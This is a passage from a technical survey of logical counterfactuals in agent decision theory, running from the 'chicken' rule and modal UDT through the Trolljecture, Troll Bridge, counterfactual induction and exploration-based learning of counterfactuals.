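Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair, which Vladimir Slepnev published in 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves would follow from it. If there is none for some action, give up.
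3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The agent never has to carry out the seemingly perverse first step, known as "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proved "the agent will not take action a", the agent would take a, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA proves only true statements, it never proves that the agent will not take a given action.

This blocks the argument in the five-and-ten problem. If PA proved "A = 5", it would also prove "A ≠ 10", and the first step would make the agent take the $10 bill. Step 6 of the argument therefore no longer follows, so Löb's theorem can't be applied.

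Slepnev applies the repair to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs the agent's own program. PA proves from the code that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If PA also proved that taking one box yields $42, the two payoffs would contradict each other, so PA would prove that the agent does not take one box. The first step would then make the agent take one box, and PA would again have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes one box.

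#### What kind of world is left?

For any ordinary program that halts, PA can prove that the program does not take the actions it in fact does not take. The repaired agent avoids this problem because it consults an oracle, and its choice depends on facts about provability that PA cannot settle. Without an oracle, the agent has to rely on the proof that it does not take an action being longer than the proofs it searches.

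A model of PA is any structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, and other models also contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. PA proves a sentence exactly when it is true in every model, so if PA does not prove that the agent won't take an action, the agent takes that action in at least one model. We can use these models as counterfactual worlds. They are consistent and satisfy every axiom of PA, even when the statement that the agent takes the action is false of the ordinary numbers.

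However, the agent acts for a strange reason in some of these worlds. In the five-and-ten problem, the repaired agent takes $5 only in models that contain a "proof" that it will not. One of the extra numbers codes this "proof", which is infinitely long when seen from outside the model. The agent in the model finds it, and its first step then makes it take the $5. The payoff is still $5, so the strange reason does no harm here.

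Benson-Tilsen lists other drawbacks. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the first step if it could edit its code. The repair is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. One could make such an agent take any action it gives probability zero, but in one framework this might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, which is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

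### Modal updateless decision theory

Benson-Tilsen also shows that the order of the search can do the work of the first step. If the agent knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, the one order that guarantees the best result is to try the highest payoff first for every action. Modal updateless decision theory uses this idea. "Updateless" refers to a family of theories in which the agent chooses a whole policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation, instead of first updating on what it sees. In the problems here there is nothing to observe, so a policy is just an action. "Modal" refers to provability logic, a modal logic that can describe the agent and its environment. *Third-person counterfactuals* gives the procedure:

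1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order.
3. If PA proves "I take this action → this outcome occurs", take the action and stop.
4. If the search ends without finding such a proof, take a default action.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate a procedure of this kind with blackmail. A researcher can release a virus that will cost an agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher has read the agent's source code and releases the virus only if the agent would pay. The agent's best outcome is to lose nothing. It first looks for a proof that paying leads to this outcome and finds none, because an agent that pays is blackmailed. It then proves that refusing leads to this outcome, because the researcher would foresee the refusal and not release the virus, so it refuses.

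Searching from the best outcome down makes spurious counterfactuals harmless. Suppose PA refutes some action, meaning it proves that the agent doesn't take it. PA then also proves, vacuously, that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent's search therefore ends at the best outcome, and the agent takes an action that provably leads to it. Since PA proves only truths, the agent gets that outcome. So if the agent doesn't get the best outcome, PA refutes none of its actions.

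Soares and Fallenstein make the stronger claim that PA never refutes any of this agent's actions. The five-and-ten problem is a counterexample if the agent considers the $10 bill first. The agent first checks whether PA proves "A = 10 → U = 10", which it does. PA can verify this short search, so it proves that the agent takes $10 and refutes "A = 5". PA therefore also proves the spurious "A = 5 → U = 10", but the agent has already taken the $10.

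### Judging an agent from outside

The procedure is safe only when the agent applies it to itself. If we use it to determine what the program that always outputs "Low" should have done, it may recommend "Med", because PA proves that "Med" would yield 3. The program's output doesn't depend on our search, so nothing prevents PA from proving that the program doesn't output anything else.

*Third-person counterfactuals* therefore adds a condition for judging an agent from outside. An action leads to an outcome if both of these hold:

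- PA proves "the agent takes the action → the outcome occurs".
- PA does not prove that the agent does not take the action.

This definition can fail to give an answer in two ways. If PA proves that the agent won't take an action, there is no model to examine in which the agent takes it, as with "High" and "Med" for the program that always outputs "Low". If PA proves neither this nor an outcome for the action, the agent takes the action in several models with different outcomes. For example, suppose action 1 wins a prize if PA is consistent, and action 2 wins it otherwise. PA is consistent, so action 1 wins the prize, but PA can't prove this. The agent finds no proof about either action and takes its default.

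In both cases we can at least see the failure from the definition. Where every action leads to some outcome, *Third-person counterfactuals* proves that modal updateless decision theory gets the best of those outcomes. The agent's search can't stop at a better outcome, because an action that provably implied it would lead to it, and the search can't miss the best of these outcomes, because some action provably implies it.

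#### The limits of the result

The result evaluates the agent's choice using the same proofs that the agent used to choose, so it doesn't rule out a mistake common to both. In a variant of the five-and-ten problem, action 2 always gives the middle outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. Since PA proves no falsehoods, any agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, but modal updateless decision theory takes action 2.

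To see why, let φ be "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not". Suppose PA proves φ. Then PA also proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. PA proves that action 2 leads to the middling outcome, and the agent's search reaches that implication before it gets to the worst outcome. So the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 leads to the best or the middling outcome. In that case PA proves that action 1 leads to two different outcomes, and therefore that the agent does not take it. So φ holds if PA proves φ, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove φ.

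The agent therefore cannot take action 1, because PA would then have proved a falsehood. Nor does PA prove that the agent won't take action 1, since the agent would then take it at the start of its search. According to the third-person definition, action 1 leads to the worst outcome and the agent has chosen well. The strange models can cause this harm because the agent takes action 1 only in models with a "proof" that it won't, and in this problem such a proof lowers the payoff.

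A stronger result holds for problems in which PA can prove that the payoff depends only on the action, which it can't do in the variant above. For every such problem that provability logic can express, some true axioms allow the agent to find the best action that any agent could take. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that a strong enough axiom about consistency is sufficient, so the axioms need not describe the particular problem. The first such axiom states that PA is consistent, the next that PA remains consistent when the first is added, and so on. How far along this sequence the axiom must be depends on the problem.

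No single version of the agent can do best in all these problems. For any decision procedure, we can design a problem that computes the procedure's action and gives a larger prize to an agent that acts differently. The procedure always gets the smaller prize. A different program that took another action would have won the larger one, but the procedure could not have won it by choosing differently, because the action to which the problem compares its choice would have changed too.

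### Testing provable implication against the general conditions

These agents use provable implication, which is also a candidate for C. We can test it against the two basic conditions, the condition on cycles from Garrabrant's theorem, and the three axioms for interventions. In the axioms, x, w and y now stand for sentences.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The antecedent holds in its own world | Yes | PA proves p → p |
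| A true antecedent gives the actual world | No | PA cannot prove every truth |
| No nontrivial cycle | Yes | Sentences in a cycle are provably equivalent |
| Effectiveness | Yes | PA proves "x and w" → x |
| Composition | Yes | If PA proves x → w, then x and "x and w" have the same consequences |
| Reversibility | No | PA may leave two equivalent sentences undecided |

The second condition fails for every true antecedent. If C(p) were the actual world for some true p, then PA with p as an extra axiom would prove every truth of arithmetic, which Gödel showed is impossible. So C returns an incomplete world even for the action the agent takes. The agent needs only the right payoff, though, and that world may still contain it.

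Provable implication has no nontrivial cycles. Each sentence in a cycle provably implies the next, and the last implies the first, so they all have the same consequences and therefore the same world. Garrabrant's theorem does not apply, since it assumes both basic conditions, but we can still rank one world above another if its sentences are a proper subset of the other's. Among the worlds that C returns, C(p) is then above every other world that contains p, because such a world also contains everything that p provably implies. We can place all remaining worlds at the bottom. Provable implication is therefore an optimal construction, but the best world is the one that contains the least, not the one most like ours. A refuted antecedent gives the world that contains every sentence.

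This ranking is a poor fit for ordinary counterfactuals. If PA proves p → q, it also proves (p and r) → q for any r. So under this rule, if adding sugar would improve the coffee, adding sugar and diesel oil would improve it too.

Reversibility requires that if PA proves both "x and w" → y and "x and y" → w, it also proves x → y. Let x be "1 + 1 = 2", w be "PA does not prove 0 = 1" and y be "PA does not prove 0 = 2". PA proves that w and y are equivalent, because a system that proves either equation is inconsistent and proves the other too, so both premises hold. But PA cannot prove x → y, since it would then prove its own consistency. As with the party equations, two possibilities remain open, because w and y are both true in some models of PA and both false in others.

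Reversibility does hold for three sentences if PA proves this:

(x → y) or (x → w)

If x implies y, the conclusion is immediate. If x implies w, then x implies "x and w", and the first premise gives y. The condition is therefore sufficient, but it is not necessary. Let x be "1 + 1 = 2" again, w be "PA is consistent" and y be "0 = 1". PA does not prove that its consistency implies 0 = 1, so the first premise of reversibility is false and the axiom holds trivially. Yet the condition fails, because it would require PA to prove its own consistency. The condition is necessary only when both premises of reversibility are true.

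## Can short proofs or likely theories pick out the right consequences?

PA proves that a refuted antecedent implies every sentence, but some of these proofs are more direct than others. In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove "A = 10 → U = 10" in a few lines from the environment's code. The spurious "A = 10 → U = 0" needs a longer proof, because PA must first prove that the agent won't take the $10. An agent may therefore be able to recognise the right consequences by their shorter proofs.

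Garrabrant turned this idea into a conjecture in May 2015, at a decision theory workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group:

If the shortest proof of "p implies q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "p implies not q", then q is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of p.

Most participants thought the conjecture must be false, but their first attempts to find a counterexample failed, and they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture".

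Garrabrant gives two examples of legitimate consequences. The first uses P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. A fast method for solving 3SAT, a problem in NP, would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. So "P = NP" is a legitimate consequence of "3SAT is in P", and "P ≠ NP" is not, whether or not P equals NP. The second example is Newcomb's problem, where "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for an agent who takes only one.

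Garrabrant left three terms informal on purpose:

- **"Legitimate counterfactual consequence"** refers to an intuition that the examples are meant to convey. A formal definition would already solve much of the problem.
- **"Much shorter"** can mean "half as long" for now. A definition that left room for an unspecified function would prevent anyone from refuting the conjecture with a single pair of sentences.
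- **"Length of the shortest proof"** doesn't name a proof system. Otherwise a critic could choose a sentence that the named system can't prove, although a stronger system proves it quickly and we believe it for that very reason.

The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition. It does not apply to "5263 = 3126", for example, because we can refute this equation in a few lines and then quickly derive both q and "not q". If the proof system proves only truths, the conjecture also gives no false consequences for true antecedents, since q must be true if p and "p implies q" are true.

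### A program that would gain by taking action 1

Sam Eisenstat refuted the conjecture in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The example has two short programs, one for the payoff U and one for the agent's action A:

```
U:  if A = 1, pay 10 when PA is consistent
              and 0 when it is not
    if A = 2, pay 5

A:  search for a PA proof of "A = 1 → U = 10"
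    if there is one, take action 1
    if there is none, take action 2
```

PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would pay 10. But PA proves that it would pay 0. The argument, which PA itself can carry out, runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1.
2. It does this only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10".
3. PA can verify a successful search, so it also proves "A = 1".
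4. PA therefore proves "U = 10".
5. Action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
6. By Gödel's result, PA is then inconsistent.
7. So the agent gets 0.

PA does not prove the opposite, "A = 1 → U ≠ 0". Since PA can't prove its own consistency, it has a model in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. An inconsistent system proves everything, so in that model the agent's search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 0.

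One implication therefore has a proof and the other has none, which counts as "much shorter" on any definition. The conjecture then implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and, by the same reasoning, PA would be inconsistent. In fact the agent finds no proof, takes action 2 and gets 5.

The example also works when both implications have proofs. Suppose the agent searches only proofs up to some length n. PA still has a short proof that action 1 yields 0, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, by tracing the agent's computation and showing that it doesn't take action 1. But that proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. Another counterexample is the variant of the five-and-ten problem in the previous section, where modal updateless decision theory takes the middle outcome.

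According to Eisenstat, the mistake is to infer from the agent's action that its search succeeded. This inference is logically valid, but it goes from effect to cause, and an intervention would block it. If we set A to 1 and cut the arrow from the search to the action, PA stays consistent and the agent gets 10.

To intervene like this in general, we would need to know which mathematical facts come before which others. It seems natural to put the consistency of PA before the agent's act. But it is hard to believe that 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes either before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122.

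#### Does the answer depend on what one knows?

A defender of the conjecture could say that counterfactuals are relative to a state of knowledge. We know that PA is consistent, so for us action 1 would yield 10. Someone who can use only what PA proves doesn't know this, and for that person action 1 might yield 0.

This reply doesn't explain why PA proves that action 1 pays 0, as if the agent could make arithmetic inconsistent by choosing action 1. A reasoner who doesn't know whether PA is consistent should also not know whether action 1 pays 10 or 0.

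### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* retells Eisenstat's example as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing has a utility of −10 if PA is inconsistent and +10 otherwise, and not crossing has a utility of 0. The agent searches for proofs of the form "this action → this utility" and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove.

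Suppose, reasoning in PA, that PA proves "crossing → −10" and the agent crosses. The agent would cross only if PA had also proved a better payoff for crossing. PA has then proved two different payoffs for something the agent provably does, so PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. PA therefore proves that if it proves "crossing → −10", then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "crossing → −10", so the agent does not cross.

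Demski objects to the agent being certain that the bridge would blow up, when it should be unsure. He doesn't object to the decision itself, since an agent that relies on proofs can't prove that the bridge is safe.

#### An agent that can weigh risks

In a second version, this certainty leads to a bad decision. The agent now has probabilities, and it is certain of whatever it can prove. It follows three rules:

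1. If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses.
2. If it gives not crossing probability 0, it doesn't cross.
3. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and doesn't cross if they are equal.

The first two rules are a version of "playing chicken". The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of the first rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. It would then never cross to maximize expected utility, so if it crossed, it would be following the first rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing leads to −10.

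The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose the explosion means a loss of only 0.000001, and the agent starts out 99% confident that it would cross for a good reason. Crossing should then be worth about 9.9. But once the agent has found the proof, it is certain that crossing would bring the small loss, so it prefers to get 0 by not crossing.

The repair from the previous section prevents spurious proofs that can make the agent reject a good action, but with it the agent can prove that taking a good action would show it to be irrational. Demski adds that Troll Bridge was originally a counterexample to theories based on proof length, which have the same problem because they generalise the chicken rule.

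#### Is the agent's reasoning really wrong?

One commenter thinks the agent's reasoning is sane. If the agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so that its own logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up. Demski replies that a chess player evaluating a move has to work out its consequences without first assuming that only a madman would play it. Otherwise her reasoning could be circular, since the move might look mad only because she avoids it.

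Another objection is that the proof depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when two actions are tied. Demski answers that we can adjust the troll to match. For example, if the agent crosses in a tie, the troll can also blow up the bridge after ties. The proof then still works, but the troll is more artificial because it now punishes whichever rule the agent uses.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests blocking a different step of the proof. The proof assumes that expected utility cannot lead an agent to cross once it has proved "crossing → −10". That is true if the agent evaluates crossing by adding it to its beliefs and seeing what follows. But the agent could store its counterfactual expectations separately and still expect +10 from crossing while supposing that such a proof exists. It would then cross for a good reason, the troll would leave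 the bridge alone, and the proof could not establish the premise it needs to apply Löb's theorem.

The drawback is that counterfactuals no longer have to agree with proofs, so something else must keep them accurate. Demski thinks they should still match the agent's conditional probabilities in situations that really arise, because otherwise someone could offer the agent bets that together guarantee it a loss. He has not yet built a theory that meets both requirements.

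### Comparing proofs from inconsistent premises

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revises Garrabrant's conjecture by adding more of what we know to the premises. Choose a set of premises, and let d(q) be the length of the shortest proof of q from them, or infinity if there is none. The value of q is then

v(q) = d(not q) / (d(q) + d(not q))

For example, if q has a proof of 100 steps and "not q" needs 9,900, then v(q) = 0.99. The premises can be inconsistent, as long as the contradiction takes a long time to find.

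In Eisenstat's example, the premises are PA, "PA is consistent" and "A = 1". They contradict one another, because PA proves that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent. But "U = 10" follows almost immediately from the definition of U, whereas a proof of "U = 0" seems to need Gödel's theorem. So the value of "U = 10" is close to 1, as it should be. The revised conjecture is that this method always picks out the right consequences for programs that provability logic can describe, if we add a strong enough axiom about the consistency of PA.

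The values are also sensible in some other cases. If the shortest contradiction has length N, every value lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). The supposition that 1 + 1 = 3 therefore supports no confident conclusions, because it quickly leads to a contradiction, while a supposition whose refutation is very long, such as the falsity of Fermat's Last Theorem, can support many. But the formula does not explain how mathematicians reasoned fairly coherently in naive set theory before Bertrand Russell found its short contradiction.

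#### The revision fails too

Eisenstat found a counterexample that again uses reasoning from the act to its cause. Let X be a mathematical sentence that is unrelated to the decision and has neither a short proof nor a short refutation. The payoffs are:

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 10 | 0 |
| Action b | 5 | 5 |

The agent takes action a if PA has a short proof that a yields 10, and otherwise takes b. There is no such proof, so it takes b.

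If we add to PA the premises that the agent takes action a and that PA proves only truths, it follows that the agent found a short proof that a leads to U = 10, and that this conclusion is true. This short argument gives "U = 10" a high value whether or not X is true. A short proof of "U = 0" would refute X, which we assumed has no short refutation. So if X is false, the method confidently gives the wrong payoff.

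Strictly speaking, this refutes a version of the conjecture that adds the truth of PA's theorems instead of its consistency, but *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* treats the original revision as having failed too. One commenter defended the result because an agent may need to infer some mathematical facts from its act. Suppose a second program checks the same mathematical fact as the agent but responds to it differently. To work out what the second program would do if the agent acted differently, we may have to infer that the fact would be different. A rule against all such inferences would therefore exclude some of the dependence on algorithms that functional decision theory is meant to capture.

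### A market for impossible suppositions

The values in the revised conjecture are not quite probabilities. In one of its examples, q has a value of about 0.67, but the values of "q and r" and "q and not r" add up to at least 0.79. A later proposal, Counterfactual Induction, replaces the formula with prices in an imaginary market.

It adapts logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Prices must change over time so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Conditional probabilities from such a market may be unreliable as counterfactuals, because the price of a false sentence may fall close to zero long before the market finds the refutation. There is then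 little to keep probabilities conditional on that sentence accurate.

Counterfactual Induction therefore has a separate set of prices for each supposition S. Roughly, the payoff of q under S can't exceed

(length of the shortest contradiction from S and q) / (length of the shortest contradiction from S)

If S alone leads to a contradiction in 1,000 steps, and S with q leads to one in 50 steps, a share in q pays at most $0.05. The payoffs of q and "not q" must add up to $1, so "not q" pays at least $0.95. The payoff of "q or r" is at most the sum of the payoffs of q and r, and it may be less even when q and r exclude each other.

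This last rule means the prices can't always be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and the claim that the event is on a given list pays $0.50 whether the list has one, two or three events. If the prices were probabilities, the claims for the four possible three-event lists would cost $3 in total, because each event is on three of those lists. The four claims pay only $2 in total, so a trader who bet against all of them would be certain to make $1.

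*Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof* proves that suitable prices exist for any combined strategy of the traders that responds continuously to prices. Each set of prices leads the traders to make certain bets, and the proof considers which prices would make those bets least profitable. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices is among the least profitable for the very bets it leads to, and the traders can't make money at those prices. The algorithm assumes that payoffs satisfying all of its rules exist.

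The theorem shows that traders can't exploit the prices, but not that the payoffs track the right consequences. The payoffs still depend on proof lengths, so if the shortest proof of a contradiction runs backwards from an act to its cause, the market will learn to predict payoffs based on that proof.

### Sampling true sentences

Proof lengths also depend on how one writes proofs, and two systems that prove the same sentences can need very different numbers of steps. Garrabrant has proposed a method that doesn't count steps. It gives every sentence a probability under the supposition p, as long as p doesn't contradict itself by logic alone:

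1. Start with a set that contains only p.
2. Draw a sentence at random, giving a sentence of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ.
3. Add the sentence if it is true and consistent with the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forever.

The probability of q is the chance that the final set implies q. The set does not initially contain the axioms of PA, so p can be a sentence that PA refutes, such as "6288 + 1048 = 3159". The procedure then rejects at least one true sentence needed to refute p.

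For every sentence q, the final set implies either q or "not q". One of the two is true, and the procedure eventually draws it. The procedure then adds that sentence unless the set already implies the opposite.

Garrabrant hopes that this preserves the appeal of short proofs. If "p implies q" has a simple proof, the procedure will probably draw the few simple truths in that proof before it draws "not q". The set then implies q, so "not q" can no longer be added. No computer can run the procedure, because step 3 requires knowing which sentences are true, but one can approximate a similar procedure that tests the sentences with PA instead.

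To see how it works in Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent and the predictor's copy of it both output "two boxes", and let p be "the agent outputs 'one box'". Two true sentences matter:

- **Match:** the copy gives the same output as the agent.
- **Old prediction:** the copy outputs "two boxes".

The sentences "match" and "old prediction" are each consistent with p, but p rules out having both. If the procedure draws "match" first, it keeps that sentence and reaches the accurate-predictor world. If it draws "old prediction" first, it reaches the old-prediction world. If "match" is three bits shorter, its weight is eight times as large. Ignoring all other sentences, the accurate-predictor world then has probability 8/9, and taking one box is worth about $889,000.

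#### Each order of draws gives an optimal construction

Suppose we fix the order of the draws in advance and list the true sentences as t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, in the order they first come up. A world here is a consistent set of sentences that contains all its consequences and settles every sentence. To compare two worlds, we find the first sentence on the list that belongs to only one of them, and rank that world higher. This lexicographic ranking doesn't depend on p.

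The procedure always produces the highest-ranked world that contains p. Let W be the world it produces and V any other world that contains p. Since both settle every sentence, they differ on some true sentence. Let tₖ be the first such sentence on the list. V agrees with W about all earlier sentences, so V contains everything the procedure kept before reaching tₖ. If V contained tₖ, then tₖ would be consistent with p and the sentences already kept, so the procedure would have added it to W too. So tₖ belongs only to W, and W ranks higher.

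We can also write the ranking as a score:

f(W) = Σ 3^−k, summed over every k for which tₖ belongs to W

The first difference between two worlds outweighs all the later ones, because 3^−k is twice the sum of all the terms after it. The actual world contains every tₖ, so it has the highest score, and both basic conditions on C hold. Self-contradictory antecedents also need a world, and we can give them the set of all sentences, ranked below the worlds already described but above every other set. By Garrabrant's 2015 theorem, the result for each order of draws then also fits some graph without loops.

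With random draws, the proposal is therefore an average of optimal constructions, and such an average need not behave like a single optimal construction. Suppose p, q and r are false, and each of three rankings has probability 1/3. In the table, each world is labeled by which of the three sentences it contains.

| Ranking, best world first | World for p | World for q | World for r |
|---|---|---|---|
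| pq, qr, rp | pq | pq | qr |
| qr, rp, pq | rp | qr | qr |
| rp, pq, qr | rp | pq | rp |

If we suppose p, then r is true with probability 2/3. The same holds for q if we suppose r, and for p if we suppose q. The most likely worlds form a nontrivial cycle, although no single ranking contains one. Majority votes can be cyclic for the same reason. This shows that averaging can produce a cycle in general, but Garrabrant's particular weights might never do so.

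The ranking favours whichever truths come up first, and these tend to be the short ones. In Eisenstat's first example, we suppose the agent takes action 1. If "PA is consistent" comes up before the arithmetic needed for Gödel's theorem, the procedure can keep it, and action 1 yields 10. If that arithmetic comes up first, the procedure has to reject "PA is consistent", and action 1 yields 0. Assigning some probability to each payoff is more reasonable than treating 0 as certain, as reasoning in PA does. But these probabilities depend on the sentences' lengths in bits, which have nothing to do with whether the agent's choice could affect the consistency of PA.

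## Can an agent learn its counterfactuals, or do without them?

An agent that faces similar choices many times can check its expectations against what happens, so it might learn its counterfactuals from experience instead of proving them. To do this, it needs to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, including ones about its own output.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use a market in which the price of a logical sentence serves as its probability. Counterfactual Induction later adapted this market. A trader can improve the prices without understanding the sentences. For example, if shares in φ and "not φ" together cost well under $1, buying both makes money whatever φ is about. They prove that the prices often reflect patterns long before the sentences are proved. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of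 π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

They have no such guarantee for probabilities conditional on a sentence that the market has learned is false.

### Why untaken actions stay unknown

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. It uses market prices to estimate how much money it will get conditional on taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher estimate. One trader starts with nearly all the money and bets that taking the $10 bill would yield nothing. The agent trusts the resulting price and takes the $5, acting on a spurious counterfactual that comes from a bet rather than a proof. The market then cancels the bet, which was conditional on taking the $10, so the trader loses nothing. The trader can repeat this every day, so the agent never learns that taking the $10 would yield more.

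A more elaborate scheme, from Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, has the same weakness. The traders make separate predictions for each possible action, but the scheme rewards them only for predictions about the action the agent takes, so nothing penalises wrong predictions about the others. Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to produce spurious counterfactuals.

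The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent fixes a small number ε and takes any action whose probability has fallen below ε. Each action then keeps a positive probability, and the rich trader loses money whenever the agent explores by taking the $10. Eventually the agent takes the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of the days. This resembles the rule of taking any action the agent can prove it won't take, except that a proof-based agent never has to act on that rule. An exploring agent has to take actions it would otherwise avoid, and a single bad one can be disastrous.

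A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post by Nisan Stiennon, calls exploration a hack. Another points out that an agent can't compare gambling machines with unknown payouts without trying the bad ones. The first commenter replies that trying a machine gives information for later rounds, whereas the agent in the post also explores in one-off problems, only to make its conditional probabilities well defined. The objection seems right for one-off problems, because the agent has no later round where it could use what it learns.

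### A predictor weaker than the agent

Exploration can also teach the wrong lesson. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is the agent's own market at a slightly earlier stage, when it had done less computing. Let p be the probability it gave to one-boxing. The agent's payoff is

$1,000,000 × p, plus $1,000 if it takes both boxes.

The agent can look up p before it acts. Suppose it explores by taking its less usual option once every 1,000 rounds, at moments the predictor can't foresee.

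| Usual choice | p | Payoff from one box | Payoff from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.999 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.001 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

An agent that usually takes one box finds whenever it explores that taking both pays $1,000 more, so it starts taking both. The predictor learns this and p falls, but taking both still pays $1,000 more in every round. The agent ends up with about $2,000 a round instead of $999,000.

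The agent's data are accurate. Exploration, like the coin in the earlier experiment on Newcomb's problem, measures the effect of an act that nobody could predict. Such an act can't change the prediction, so a causal decision theorist can accept the result. But the agent's usual choice is predictable, and exploration does not measure the effect of changing that choice.

If the predictor could foresee the exploration, the agent would learn the opposite, because exploring with one box would pay $1,000,000 and exploring with both would pay $1,000. The predictor can foresee it if the agent decides early whether to explore, which leaves time to work out the decision. The agent then uses its early expectations as its counterfactuals and takes one box.

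Those expectations leave out whatever the agent has learned since. Suppose taking both boxes pays an extra $1,000,000 if a sentence X is true. The predictor and the agent's early stage both give X probability 1/2, but the agent knows whether X is true when it acts. The best plan is to take both boxes exactly when X is true, which makes p equal to 1/2. If X is false, the agent should take one box, which pays $500,000. But its early expectation for taking both is $1,000 plus half of $1,000,000, or $501,000, so it takes both.

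The agent can't simply update the early expectations, because by the later stage it knows whether it is exploring, and some actions have probability zero again. Stiennon proposed using an idea from differential privacy to keep the agent from knowing whether it is exploring while letting it use everything else it knows at the later stage, but withdrew the proposal because of major flaws.

### Choosing counterfactuals for their usefulness

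Stiennon's next proposal starts from a simpler setting, in which a hidden state determines each action's payoff. Usually the agent chooses freely, but with a small probability ε the environment forces a random action on it. The agent's observation determines both the hidden state and whether the agent is free, but the agent doesn't know which observations go with which state. It reports an expected payoff for each action, and on free rounds the environment carries out the action with the highest reported payoff.

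The agent also receives correct probabilities for everything that happens in a round. These probabilities depend on the agent's own behaviour, so the definition is circular. Stiennon resolves this circularity with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that use the device.

For example, suppose the hidden state is the weather, with rain and sun equally likely, and these are the payoffs:

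| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 10 |

There are six possible observations, three for each kind of weather: one for a free round, one for a round where the agent is forced to take an umbrella, and one for a round where it is forced to go without. The agent can tell which rounds are free, but not which observations share the same weather, so it needs a rule for matching them. To evaluate going without an umbrella on a free round, it uses the payoff from the matching forced round, along with the payoffs from any free rounds of the same kind when it went without.

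Suppose the agent matches free sunny rounds with forced rainy ones. It then expects 0 from going without an umbrella in the sun, so it carries one, gets 5 instead of 10, and never discovers the mistake. It averages only about 5 on free rounds with this matching, compared with 7.5 with the correct one. Stiennon's agent finds the correct matching here because it considers all possible matchings and picks the one with the highest expected utility before it sees its observation.

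"Optimal" has a different meaning here than in the optimal construction, where the best world is the one most like the actual world. Stiennon's agent chooses a whole rule for forming counterfactuals, according to how much it will gain by using that rule. These two standards can favor different counterfactuals. If going without an umbrella in the sun yielded only 4, taking the umbrella would be best in all weather, and both matchings would lead to the same acts. The agent might then pick the wrong matching and falsely believe that going without an umbrella in the sun would yield 0.

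In effect, the rule chooses what to hold fixed. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* illustrates this with someone who guesses heads before a coin lands tails. Had they guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails if we hold the coin fixed, but it would have landed heads if we hold fixed that the guess was wrong. The two calculations are equally simple formally, and only a causal model of the world makes the second one silly.

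#### What Stiennon proves

One theorem bounds the error in the payoff the agent expects from the action it takes. On free rounds, with probability at least 1 − √ε, this error is at most 4√ε times the largest possible payoff. If ε is 0.0001, the error is at most 4% of the largest possible payoff at least 99% of the time. The theorem gives no such guarantee for actions the agent doesn't take.

The other theorem gives the agent's overall expected utility:

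E[U] = ε × (average payoff of a random action) + (1 − ε) × (average payoff of the best action in each state)

No agent can do better in this setting, because it can't control the first term, and the second is the most it could get even if it knew the hidden state. In the umbrella example with ε = 0.01, the total is 0.05 + 7.425 = 7.475.

The setting excludes some of the hardest problems. Payoffs depend only on the action and the hidden state, so the setting can't represent Troll Bridge, where crossing as an exploration brings disaster. Stiennon says that if the setting were extended to include Troll Bridge, the agent would be afraid to cross. Exploring at every stage of a logical inductor might solve this, but Stiennon has not worked it out.

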